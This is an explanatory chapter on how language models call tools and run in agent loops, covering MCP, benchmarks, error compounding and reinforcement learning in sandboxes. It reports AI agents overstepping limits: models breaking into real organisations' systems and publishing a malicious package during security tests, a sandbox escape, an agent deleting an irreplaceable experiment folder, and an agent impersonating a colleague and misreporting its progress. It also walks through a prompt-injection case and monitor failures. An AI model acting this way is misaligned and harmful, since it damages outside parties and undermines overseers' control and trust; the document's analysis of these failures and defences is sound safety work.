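Before function calling, developers connected models to tools by describing a format in the prompt and writing a script to find requests in the model's output. This broke easily because a model might write "Action: weather, Boston" in one answer and "Let me check the weather in Boston" in the next, and a script written to match the first form would miss the second. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in 2023 and 2024 from prompting models to use tools towards training them to do so, because prompting used many tokens and was unreliable on long tasks.

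On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), they were fine-tuned to detect when a user's message needed a function and to respond with JSON that fit the function's declaration. Developers could now send schemas in a dedicated part of the request and tell the model to call a particular function. Willison described the feature as fine-tuning for ReAct, a prompting method that mixes reasoning with actions.

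Developers can use function calling to extract structured data from text, even if the function they declare doesn't exist. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer declares a function that takes a list of people with their names, birthdays and locations. The model fills in the arguments from a Wikipedia article, and the developer keeps them as data.

### Constrained decoding

Fine-tuning makes a valid call likely, but one missing bracket can stop a program from reading the call. Constrained decoding prevents such errors as the model writes. Before each token is chosen, software works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones.

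In the weather example, suppose the model has reached the value of "unit", and that each of these words is a single token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| celsius | 55% | yes | 79% |
| kelvin | 20% | no | 0% |
| fahrenheit | 15% | yes | 21% |
| degrees | 10% | no | 0% |

The two allowed words had a combined probability of 70%, so the probability of "celsius" becomes 55 / 70, or 79%. Schick and colleagues disabled Toolformer's tools with a simple constraint of this kind, setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero.

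Lambert notes that commercial systems offer constrained decoding as a "strict mode", and that some laboratories also train models specifically for it. Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call but not its content. A request for the weather in Boston fits the schema even if the user wanted Austin. The constraint can also hide a tool's limits. A user who asks for kelvin will get celsius or fahrenheit, although it might have been better for the model to explain that the tool doesn't offer kelvin.

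### Parallel calls, code and computer use

A model can write several calls in one response if none of them depends on another's result. To compare the weather in Boston and Paris, it can request both at once, and the software can run the two calls at the same time. Each call has an identifier so that the model can match results to requests. If the model has to find a customer's account number before it can look up an order, the second call must wait for the first result.

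Most tools do one job, but a tool that runs code can do almost anything a program can. Lambert's example is printing π to 50 digits. A model that recites them from memory may get one wrong, but with a code tool it writes a short program to compute them. The same tool can sort a spreadsheet or draw a chart, so developers don't need to declare a separate function for each. It is harder to control than a single-purpose tool, because a schema can check that the argument is text but not what the program will do. Developers therefore usually run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network.

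Computer use extends function calling to programs that have no interface except a screen. The model receives a screenshot and writes a call, such as one to click at certain coordinates or type some text. Software performs the action and returns a new screenshot. WebGPT's commands for scrolling and following links were an early, text-only version.

Computer use works with almost any program a person can operate, but it needs many more steps than calling a dedicated function. Booking a meeting might take a dozen clicks instead of one call to a calendar function. The schema also helps less, because a click at x = 412, y = 230 is a valid call whether the button there saves a document or deletes it.

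### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling left developers with a lot of repeated work. If 10 AI applications each need to reach 50 services, and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 500 connectors. With a shared standard, developers add support once to each application and each service, for a total of 60 implementations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems.

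MCP divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or coding tool. A server gives access to one service, such as a calendar or database, and may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol documentation specifies that each client within the host connects to exactly one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients. This helps keep the servers separate.

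Servers can offer three things: tools, read-only data (which MCP calls resources) and reusable prompts. The protocol standardises the messages for listing and using them. A client first asks for the server's tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. To search for otters, it then sends a message with this core:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search",
            "arguments": {"q": "otters"}}}
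```

The model writes a call in the format it learned in training, which still differs between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The host translates the call into this MCP message and translates the result back, so a company can change its model without rebuilding its servers. MCP doesn't determine how the host chooses which tools to show the model, or when the host should ask the user for permission.

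Before the version of 28 July 2026, clients and servers opened a session that later messages depended on. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request now carries all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of a server can answer, which makes large services easier to run. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return an identifier that the model includes in its next call. The MCP developers found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it to other tools.

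A server can also answer a call by requesting more information, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

The same announcement reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software packages. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year, and reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so these numbers show how common MCP is in software development rather than how many people use it. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026 moves the next version from December to 30 March 2027.

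### When there are too many tools

Making tools easy to connect creates a problem, because every tool's definition takes up space in the context window. If each definition takes 200 tokens, 300 tools take 60,000 tokens before the user has typed anything, which is about 29 times GPT-3's context window. A long list can also contain several tools with similar names, which makes the model more likely to choose the wrong one.

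The July 2026 version of MCP reduces repeated computation by giving tool lists a fixed order and specifying how long clients can keep them. A provider can reuse its earlier computation when the start of a prompt stays the same. The tool definitions still take up space in the context window, though.

One remedy is to load definitions only when the model needs them. The model starts with a single tool that searches the others. If it searches for "calendar", software gives it the full definitions of the few best matches. Hu and colleagues describe earlier research systems built on similar ideas, including AnyTool, which narrowed down a large collection of tools in stages, and Gorilla, which retrieved up-to-date documentation. But the model can't use a tool the search misses.

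The other remedy deals with results, which can take up even more space than definitions. Suppose the task is to total the overdue invoices among 200 orders. With ordinary calls, all 200 invoices enter the context, and at 300 tokens each they would take 60,000 tokens. The model can instead write a program that calls the tools:

```
total = 0
for order in list_orders(month="October"):
    invoice = get_invoice(order.id)
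    if invoice.overdue:
        total += invoice.amount
print(total)
```

The invoices stay in the program's memory, and only the total enters the context. The arithmetic is also more reliable. But the model never reads the invoices, so it can't notice that one is a duplicate or in another currency. Anthropic offers both remedies, as "tool search" and "programmatic tool calling". *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for them.

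### Measuring the accuracy of calls

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks the structure of a model's function calls. Its software parses each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and checks these parts against the reference answer and the function's definition. Comparing the text character by character would reject many good calls because, for example, the order of the arguments usually makes no difference. The software doesn't have to run the functions, so the test can cover thousands of them. Some questions come with no suitable function, and the model passes by not making a call.

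Longer tasks need a different kind of check, since different calls can lead to the same outcome. The third version of the leaderboard had 4,951 tests, of which 1,000 involved several turns of conversation. *LoopTool* (2025) explains that these tests check the state of the simulated system after each turn. If the task is to move a file, the file has to end up in the right place, whichever commands the model used.

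Patil and colleagues found that the leading models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, changing circumstances and long tasks. The fourth version of the benchmark therefore gives most of its weight to these harder tasks. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists the weights as 40% for agent tasks that involve web search or memory, 30% for conversations of several turns, 20% for single-turn calls and 10% for avoiding calls when no function fits.

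Scores on other benchmarks in 2026 fit this pattern. Lambert reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA, scored 92.9% on the telecom part of τ-bench, which tests customer service with tools. It scored 54.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents have to complete whole tasks on a computer. The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter, so length alone may not explain the gap.

An average score can also hide inconsistency. τ-bench has a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a task only if the model succeeds in all k attempts. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass four in a row about 66% of the time. For a company that handles the same request every day, pass^k is more informative than pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts.

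### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the fact that tool results enter the same stream of tokens as the user's instructions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one email tells the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The model may treat this as an instruction rather than as text to summarise, and write a call to the email tool. The call will fit the schema, so neither validation nor constrained decoding will stop it.

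OpenAI warned in its 2023 release that text from a tool could make a model take unintended actions, and cited a demonstration of such an attack. MCP adds another route for these attacks. Tool descriptions also come from servers and enter the context before the model makes any call, so a malicious server could put instructions in them.

Training models to ignore instructions in tool results makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, and even a low failure rate matters for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text. If a model resists 99% of injected instructions and each attempt is independent, an agent that encounters 100 of them has a 63% chance of following at least one. Attackers can also improve their wording after each failure.

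Other defences limit what a deceived model can do. OpenAI advised developers to use information only from trusted tools, and to require the user's confirmation before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification also recommends that clients show users the inputs of a call before sending it. Checking the inputs matters even for tools that seem harmless, because a web search can leak a password if the query contains it.

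Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, which helps the host decide when to ask for confirmation. However, a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. A stricter approach is to withhold dangerous combinations of tools. For example, an agent that can read incoming email but can't send anything is unable to forward an invoice, though it can still write a misleading summary.

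People who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, which makes confirmation less dependable. Confirmation also requires someone to be present, and a persistent agent may run overnight with nobody watching. If the agent saves injected text in its memory, the instructions in that text can take effect in a later session.

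## The agent loop

One function call is enough to check the weather, but most jobs take several actions, and the best next action often depends on the result of the last one. An agent loop therefore runs the model again after every result.

### The loop in a dozen lines

Almost every agent runs some version of this program:

```
context = [instructions, tool schemas, task]
repeat up to max_rounds times:
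    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    if the call is allowed:
        result = run(the call)
    else:
        result = "Permission denied"
    add result to context
return "Stopped: too many rounds"
```

One line of code in the loop runs the model, and ordinary software does everything else. If a tool call fails, the error message is used as the result and the loop continues. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or when it reaches the limit on rounds.

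Suppose a user wants the dates in a file of sales records rewritten in year-month-day order. The trajectory, meaning the full record of the attempt, could look like this:

| Round | Reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the current format | Show the first lines | 03/04/2025, 05/04/2025 |
| 2 | Day or month first? A first number above 12 would settle it | Search for one | 17/04/2025 on line 58 |
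| 3 | The day comes first | Run a conversion program | Error: no date on line 212 |
| 4 | Skip blank dates | Run the corrected program | 1,840 dates converted |
| 5 | Finished, but the user should know about the gap | None: the model writes its reply | – |

A programmer scripting this job in advance would have had to foresee both the ambiguous dates and the missing one. In the loop, each problem appeared in a result, and the model could base its next action on that result.

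### ReAct

WebGPT already ran a model in a loop, but it didn't write out reasoning between commands. Chain-of-thought prompting produced reasoning, but the model couldn't look anything up. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined the two and gave the loop its first clear statement. At step t, the model chooses an action from this context:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, such as a search result, and each a is an action. ReAct expands the set of actions the model can choose from A, the ordinary actions, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. An action from L is a thought. It has no effect on the outside world and produces no observation, so the new context is the old one with the thought added. In the sales example, the remark about a number above 12 is a thought that makes a useful search more likely in the next step.

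The researchers tested ReAct on PaLM 540B by putting a few complete trajectories in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They used six trajectories for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In a second test, Fever, the model had to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The model could search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. The researchers kept the search weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

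| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning only (chain of thought) | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Reasoning only, vote over 21 samples | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct fails to answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, then ReAct if fewer than half agree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on both tests. On HotpotQA, ReAct still did slightly worse than reasoning without access to Wikipedia. Combining the two methods worked best, presumably because the model's memory and the search failed on different questions. Systems trained for these tests still scored far higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

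To find out why ReAct trailed on HotpotQA, the researchers read 200 trajectories, half from each method and half of them successful. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and this category included cases where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Yao and colleagues suspected that always choosing the most likely token contributed to the repetition. Next-token prediction would also be expected to produce it, since a context full of repeated actions makes another repetition likely.

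ReAct helped much more on tasks that required taking actions. ALFWorld is a text game where the player does household chores, such as finding a lamp and examining an object under it, and a chore can take more than 50 actions. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts and 37% for BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. Even the worst ReAct prompt succeeded in 48%. On WebShop, where the model has to buy a product that fits a description, ReAct raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, still below the 59.6% achieved by expert humans.

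Without thoughts, the model lost track of where things were or failed to break the chore into parts. When Yao and colleagues restricted the thoughts to the state of the game and what remained to be done, the best score fell to 53%. Much of the benefit therefore came from freer reasoning, such as working out where in a house a lamp is likely to be.

### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. A user typed in a role and up to five goals. The program had GPT-4 split the work into subtasks, search the web, save files and continue without further instructions. AutoGPT soon became the top trending project on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, because it let anybody with a paid OpenAI account watch a model pursue a goal by itself. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it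 looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets.

AutoGPT rarely finished anything difficult. It made up information and often repeated the same subtask endlessly, much as ReAct had. It was also expensive, because the loop resends the context to the model every round. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, so 50 rounds averaging 6,000 tokens of context would cost at least $9.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed AutoGPT's problems on the limited context window, and developers also thought the program forgot what it had already done. A second weakness was that AutoGPT relied on the model to judge its own progress. A task like market research has no test to catch the model's mistakes, so an error in one subtask carries into the next. Later agents succeed with much the same loop, which suggests that the model was the main limitation.

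### SWE-agent and the interface

Programming gives an agent better feedback, and SWE-bench became the standard test of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test. Each task comes from a real issue (a problem report) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code to fix the problem. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set failed until human programmers fixed the problem, and it should also pass with the model's change. The other set passed both before and after the human fix and should still pass, so a change that breaks something else doesn't count.

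In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) used this benchmark to study the interface between a model and a computer. They observed that programmers work with editors designed for people, while agents had only a bare command line. For example, a command that edits a file often prints nothing, so the model gets no sign of whether the edit worked.

SWE-agent gave the model a few simple commands. A file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. A syntax checker rejected any edit that introduced a serious error and prompted the model to try again. Searches that found more than 50 matches returned only a suggestion to narrow the query. Commands that produced no output returned the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output."

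With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks. The best earlier system, which retrieved relevant files and had a model write the fix in one go, solved 3.8%. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time and tested each version on 300 of the tasks, always with the same model:

| Interface | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
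| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |

A difference of 3 points is only nine tasks, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The larger ones are hard to dismiss. A surprising one is that showing search results one at a time, as many text editors do, was worse than having no search commands. The model went through every match in turn and used up its budget or its context window.

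The syntax check was meant to stop one bad edit from leading to more. More than half of the runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. The model eventually completed 90.5% of the edits it attempted, but only 57.2% after a first failure. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

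Anthropic had a similar experience with its own SWE-bench agent and spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. The model kept making mistakes with file paths after it moved to another folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require the full path from the top of the file system, and the mistakes stopped. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should redesign software itself for use by machines, so that it needs no special layer for agents.

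### What the harness does

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is all the software around the model. The harness puts the standing instructions and tool schemas in the context. It runs the model's tool calls and turns the results, including errors and empty outputs, into text the model can use. It also decides when to stop a run. SWE-agent, for example, had a budget of $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed when that ran out.

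The harness also enforces permissions. Instructing the model not to delete files only makes deletion less likely, whereas the harness can refuse to run a delete command. But a model with a general command line can delete a file in many ways, so it can easily get around a list of forbidden commands by accident. A sandbox is safer because it limits what any command can reach. Ideally it has no network connection and holds no passwords that the agent doesn't need.

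The harness itself can also fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the directing agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

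How much a harness should do has changed as models have improved. SWE-agent's developers later wrote mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. The model's only tool is bash, a standard command line, and each command runs as a separate process. The harness adds every model output and command result to the context and removes nothing. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) points out that the original version didn't use function calling. Instead, the harness searched the model's text for a command to run. PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent* page reports that the agent scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people checked for clarity and fairness. Its developers now consider many of their special tools from 2024 unnecessary.

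This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because the special commands made up for weaknesses of GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models handle an ordinary command line much better. A simple harness also makes it easier to compare models. The SWE-bench website has a separate ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so differences in score come mainly from the models.

The scores have become hard to interpret, though. OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't given in the issue. OpenAI also got leading models from three companies to reproduce details of the tasks or the human fixes from memory, which means their training data included them. Even code that passes fairly may not be good enough for real use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates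 AI systems, asked four maintainers of the projects to review changes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the changes.

### Fixed workflows and open loops

A developer who knows the steps of a job in advance may not need an agent loop and can use a workflow instead, in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps. For example, a refund service could use one model call to classify the message, look up the purchase in a database, and use a second call to draft the reply. The code can check the result after each stage, and the cost is easy to predict. Workflows can also repeat steps. Anthropic describes one in which one model call writes a translation and another criticises it, repeating until the result is good enough.

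A workflow fails when a case doesn't fit the plan. If the customer's message concerns two orders, one of them a gift that someone else paid for, the workflow can handle it only if the programmer planned for that case. An agent can look up both orders and ask about the gift, but it can also take 20 rounds to answer a question that needed two. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works and to save agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Workflows and agents also combine well, since one stage of a workflow can be an agent with a narrow task and a strict limit.

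### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no mistake is ever repaired, the chance of completing N steps is:

success = pᴺ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Its chance of having made no mistakes falls below half at step 69. If it got 99.9% of its steps right, it would complete the task 90% of the time.

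Real agents can repair mistakes, as in round 4 of the sales example. If r is the share of mistakes that an agent notices and repairs before they do damage, the formula becomes:

success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ᴺ

If each step is 99% reliable, an agent succeeds at a 100-step task 37% of the time. Repairing half of its mistakes raises that to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. But some mistakes can't be repaired, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

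Measurements only partly agree with the simple formula. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model solved 22%. Other models did much better on long tasks, and three still solved at least 79% of the longest ones.

*Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to errors that persist once a model has gone wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because when errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs are free of them. The longer tasks may have been harder from the beginning. For another model, GLM-4.5 Air, 1% of runs on short tasks ended before completing the first subtask, compared with 25% on the longest tasks.

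Errors do persist, however. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering and computer use, where every step was labelled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake solved the task.

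Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended more on the task and its feedback than on the harness. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes on their own but recovered when a failing test or an error message revealed them. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. SWE-agent's syntax check fits this finding because it adds feedback that the command line doesn't give.

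Feedback helps only if the model acts on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate each one. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence, but it suggests that many failures were avoidable. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

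Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state before the mistake would have saved only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. They thought it more promising to have an independent judge read the unused evidence, and to check the agent's assumptions against the real files or web pages.

Such judges are hard to build from general models. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a trajectory, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of the runs. A small model (4 billion parameters) trained for this purpose did better. Using it to choose among several attempts at the same task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Choosing among attempts requires running the whole task several times,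 which is fine in a sandbox but impossible when the task is to negotiate with a supplier.

When a task divides into very small steps, voting on each step can make success much more likely. If three independent attempts at a step are each right 99% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach to complete a task of a million steps without an error. Voting requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one, which is hard to ensure for a step such as "choose a design for the database".

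An agent can also pass the final test even though something went wrong earlier in the run. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a program. It deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The program then built correctly, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

### Succeeding on every trial

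*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pass^k measure, which requires an agent to succeed in all k attempts at a task. The agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. GPT-4 plays the customer and gradually reveals what the customer wants during the conversation. At the end, software compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

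If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the eight attempts include at least two successes.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, solved an average of 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 for the shop, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2% (0.612⁸), so the model must have handled some tasks much more reliably than others. A company could use this difference if it knew in advance which requests the model would handle reliably.

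In 36 failed shop conversations, the most common problem was a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp in an exchange or an incorrect price. In a quarter of the failures, the agent broke the shop's policy. The shop allows only one exchange per order, for example, so the agent has to collect all the items first. In one conversation, GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, and the customer could no longer exchange the second.

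The researchers also removed the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's score for the shop fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests the model had mostly relied on common sense. Its score for the airline, whose rules about baggage and membership levels are harder to guess, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

An agent can pass the check by leaving the database in the correct state, even if it never asked for the customer's consent as the policy requires. A successor, τ²-bench, makes the conversations more realistic. In its telecom tasks, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes them, the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk the customer through a repair as a support worker would. Scores have risen a lot since 2024, as Nemotron 3 Ultra's result on the telecom tasks shows.

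### Agents outside the sandbox

In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had broken into real organisations' computers during capture-the-flag security tests, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described three cases. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that its first scan had missed.

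In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software. It needed an email address to open an account, and to get one it first tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for that number. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that system to get into the company's database.

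Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

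In July, Anthropic considered these events closer to a failure of the harness and of its own procedures than to a failure of the models. It revised that view in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning, where they often described the internet as a simulation. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its run and edited the evidence in its context. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

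Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The first resembles the ignored evidence in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, but here the model discussed the evidence and explained it away. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most of the restarted runs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

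Both accounts can be right. The models behaved badly, and a working sandbox would have contained them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), however, describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's models had gone further in July, when they escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

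When Anthropic ran monitors on the old transcripts, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Simpler precautions had also been missing. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and none of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.

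## Training models inside the loop

ReAct and SWE-agent ran models in a loop without changing their weights. The models had learned to continue text and follow instructions, but they had little or no practice using a terminal or browser over many steps. Since 2025, developers have also trained models inside the loop. The model attempts a whole task with working tools, a check grades the outcome, and reinforcement learning makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

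### From single answers to whole attempts

When DeepSeek trained R1, each attempt ended when the model wrote its answer, so the model never had to respond to the result of an action. WebGPT had been trained to use a browser in 2021, but its reward came from a model that predicted human preferences, and reinforcement learning helped only a little.

OpenAI made the newer approach widely known in 2025. Its deep research agent, released in February, searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report. Its o3 model, released in April, calls tools in the middle of its chain of thought, so it can run a short program, for example, and continue reasoning from the output. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train both to use tools, but published little about how.

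More detail came from companies that release their models' weights or describe their methods, such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) described a research agent that took an average of 23 reasoning steps and visited more than 200 web addresses per task. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and the company credits almost all of the gain to reinforcement learning on whole attempts. A month later, *Kimi K2* (2025) described a general model trained in both real and synthetic environments.

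### One training episode

A training environment holds what the model needs for one task. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task in Terminal-Bench: a written instruction, a container (an isolated system with its own files and programs), a set of tests, and a reference solution. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, all made by hand. Training uses thousands of tasks and doesn't need reference solutions, because the reward comes from the tests.

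Suppose the task is to repair a backup script that fails on file names with spaces. Software starts a fresh container and gives the model the instruction. The trajectory could then look like this:

| Text in the trajectory | Written by | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool schemas and the task | Harness | 0 |
| Reasoning, then a command that runs the script on "holiday photo.jpg" | Model | 1 |
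| Error: no file named "holiday" | Command line | 0 |
| Reasoning, then an edit that puts the file name in quotation marks | Model | 1 |
| Message that the edit succeeded | Harness | 0 |
| Statement that the script now works | Model | 1 |

The tests then back up several files with awkward names and compare the copies with the originals. The reward is 1 if every copy matches and 0 otherwise. Software then deletes the container. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes the same sequence, with several thousand containers running at once.

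The update is close to the one that trained R1, with a mask added. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as:

J = (1/N) Σ Σₜ Mₜ · min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aₜ )

The outer sum runs over trajectories and the inner sum over their tokens. The mask Mₜ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for any other, and N is the number of tokens the model wrote. As in GRPO, Aₜ is the advantage and ρₜ is the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability when the model wrote it.

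Without the mask, training would also change the probability of the error message. The model would become more likely to write such messages itself, instead of waiting for the real result, after a successful attempt, and worse at predicting what the command line prints after a failed one. The masked text remains in the context when the model chooses its next action, so the update can still teach the model what to do after this kind of error.

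*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a full recipe for training small open models on command-line tasks. Each update used 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, each attempt in its own copy of the container. An attempt typically took 25 to 30 steps, with a limit of 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. One update therefore drew on about 7,000 steps but only 256 rewards, one per attempt.

### Where the tasks come from

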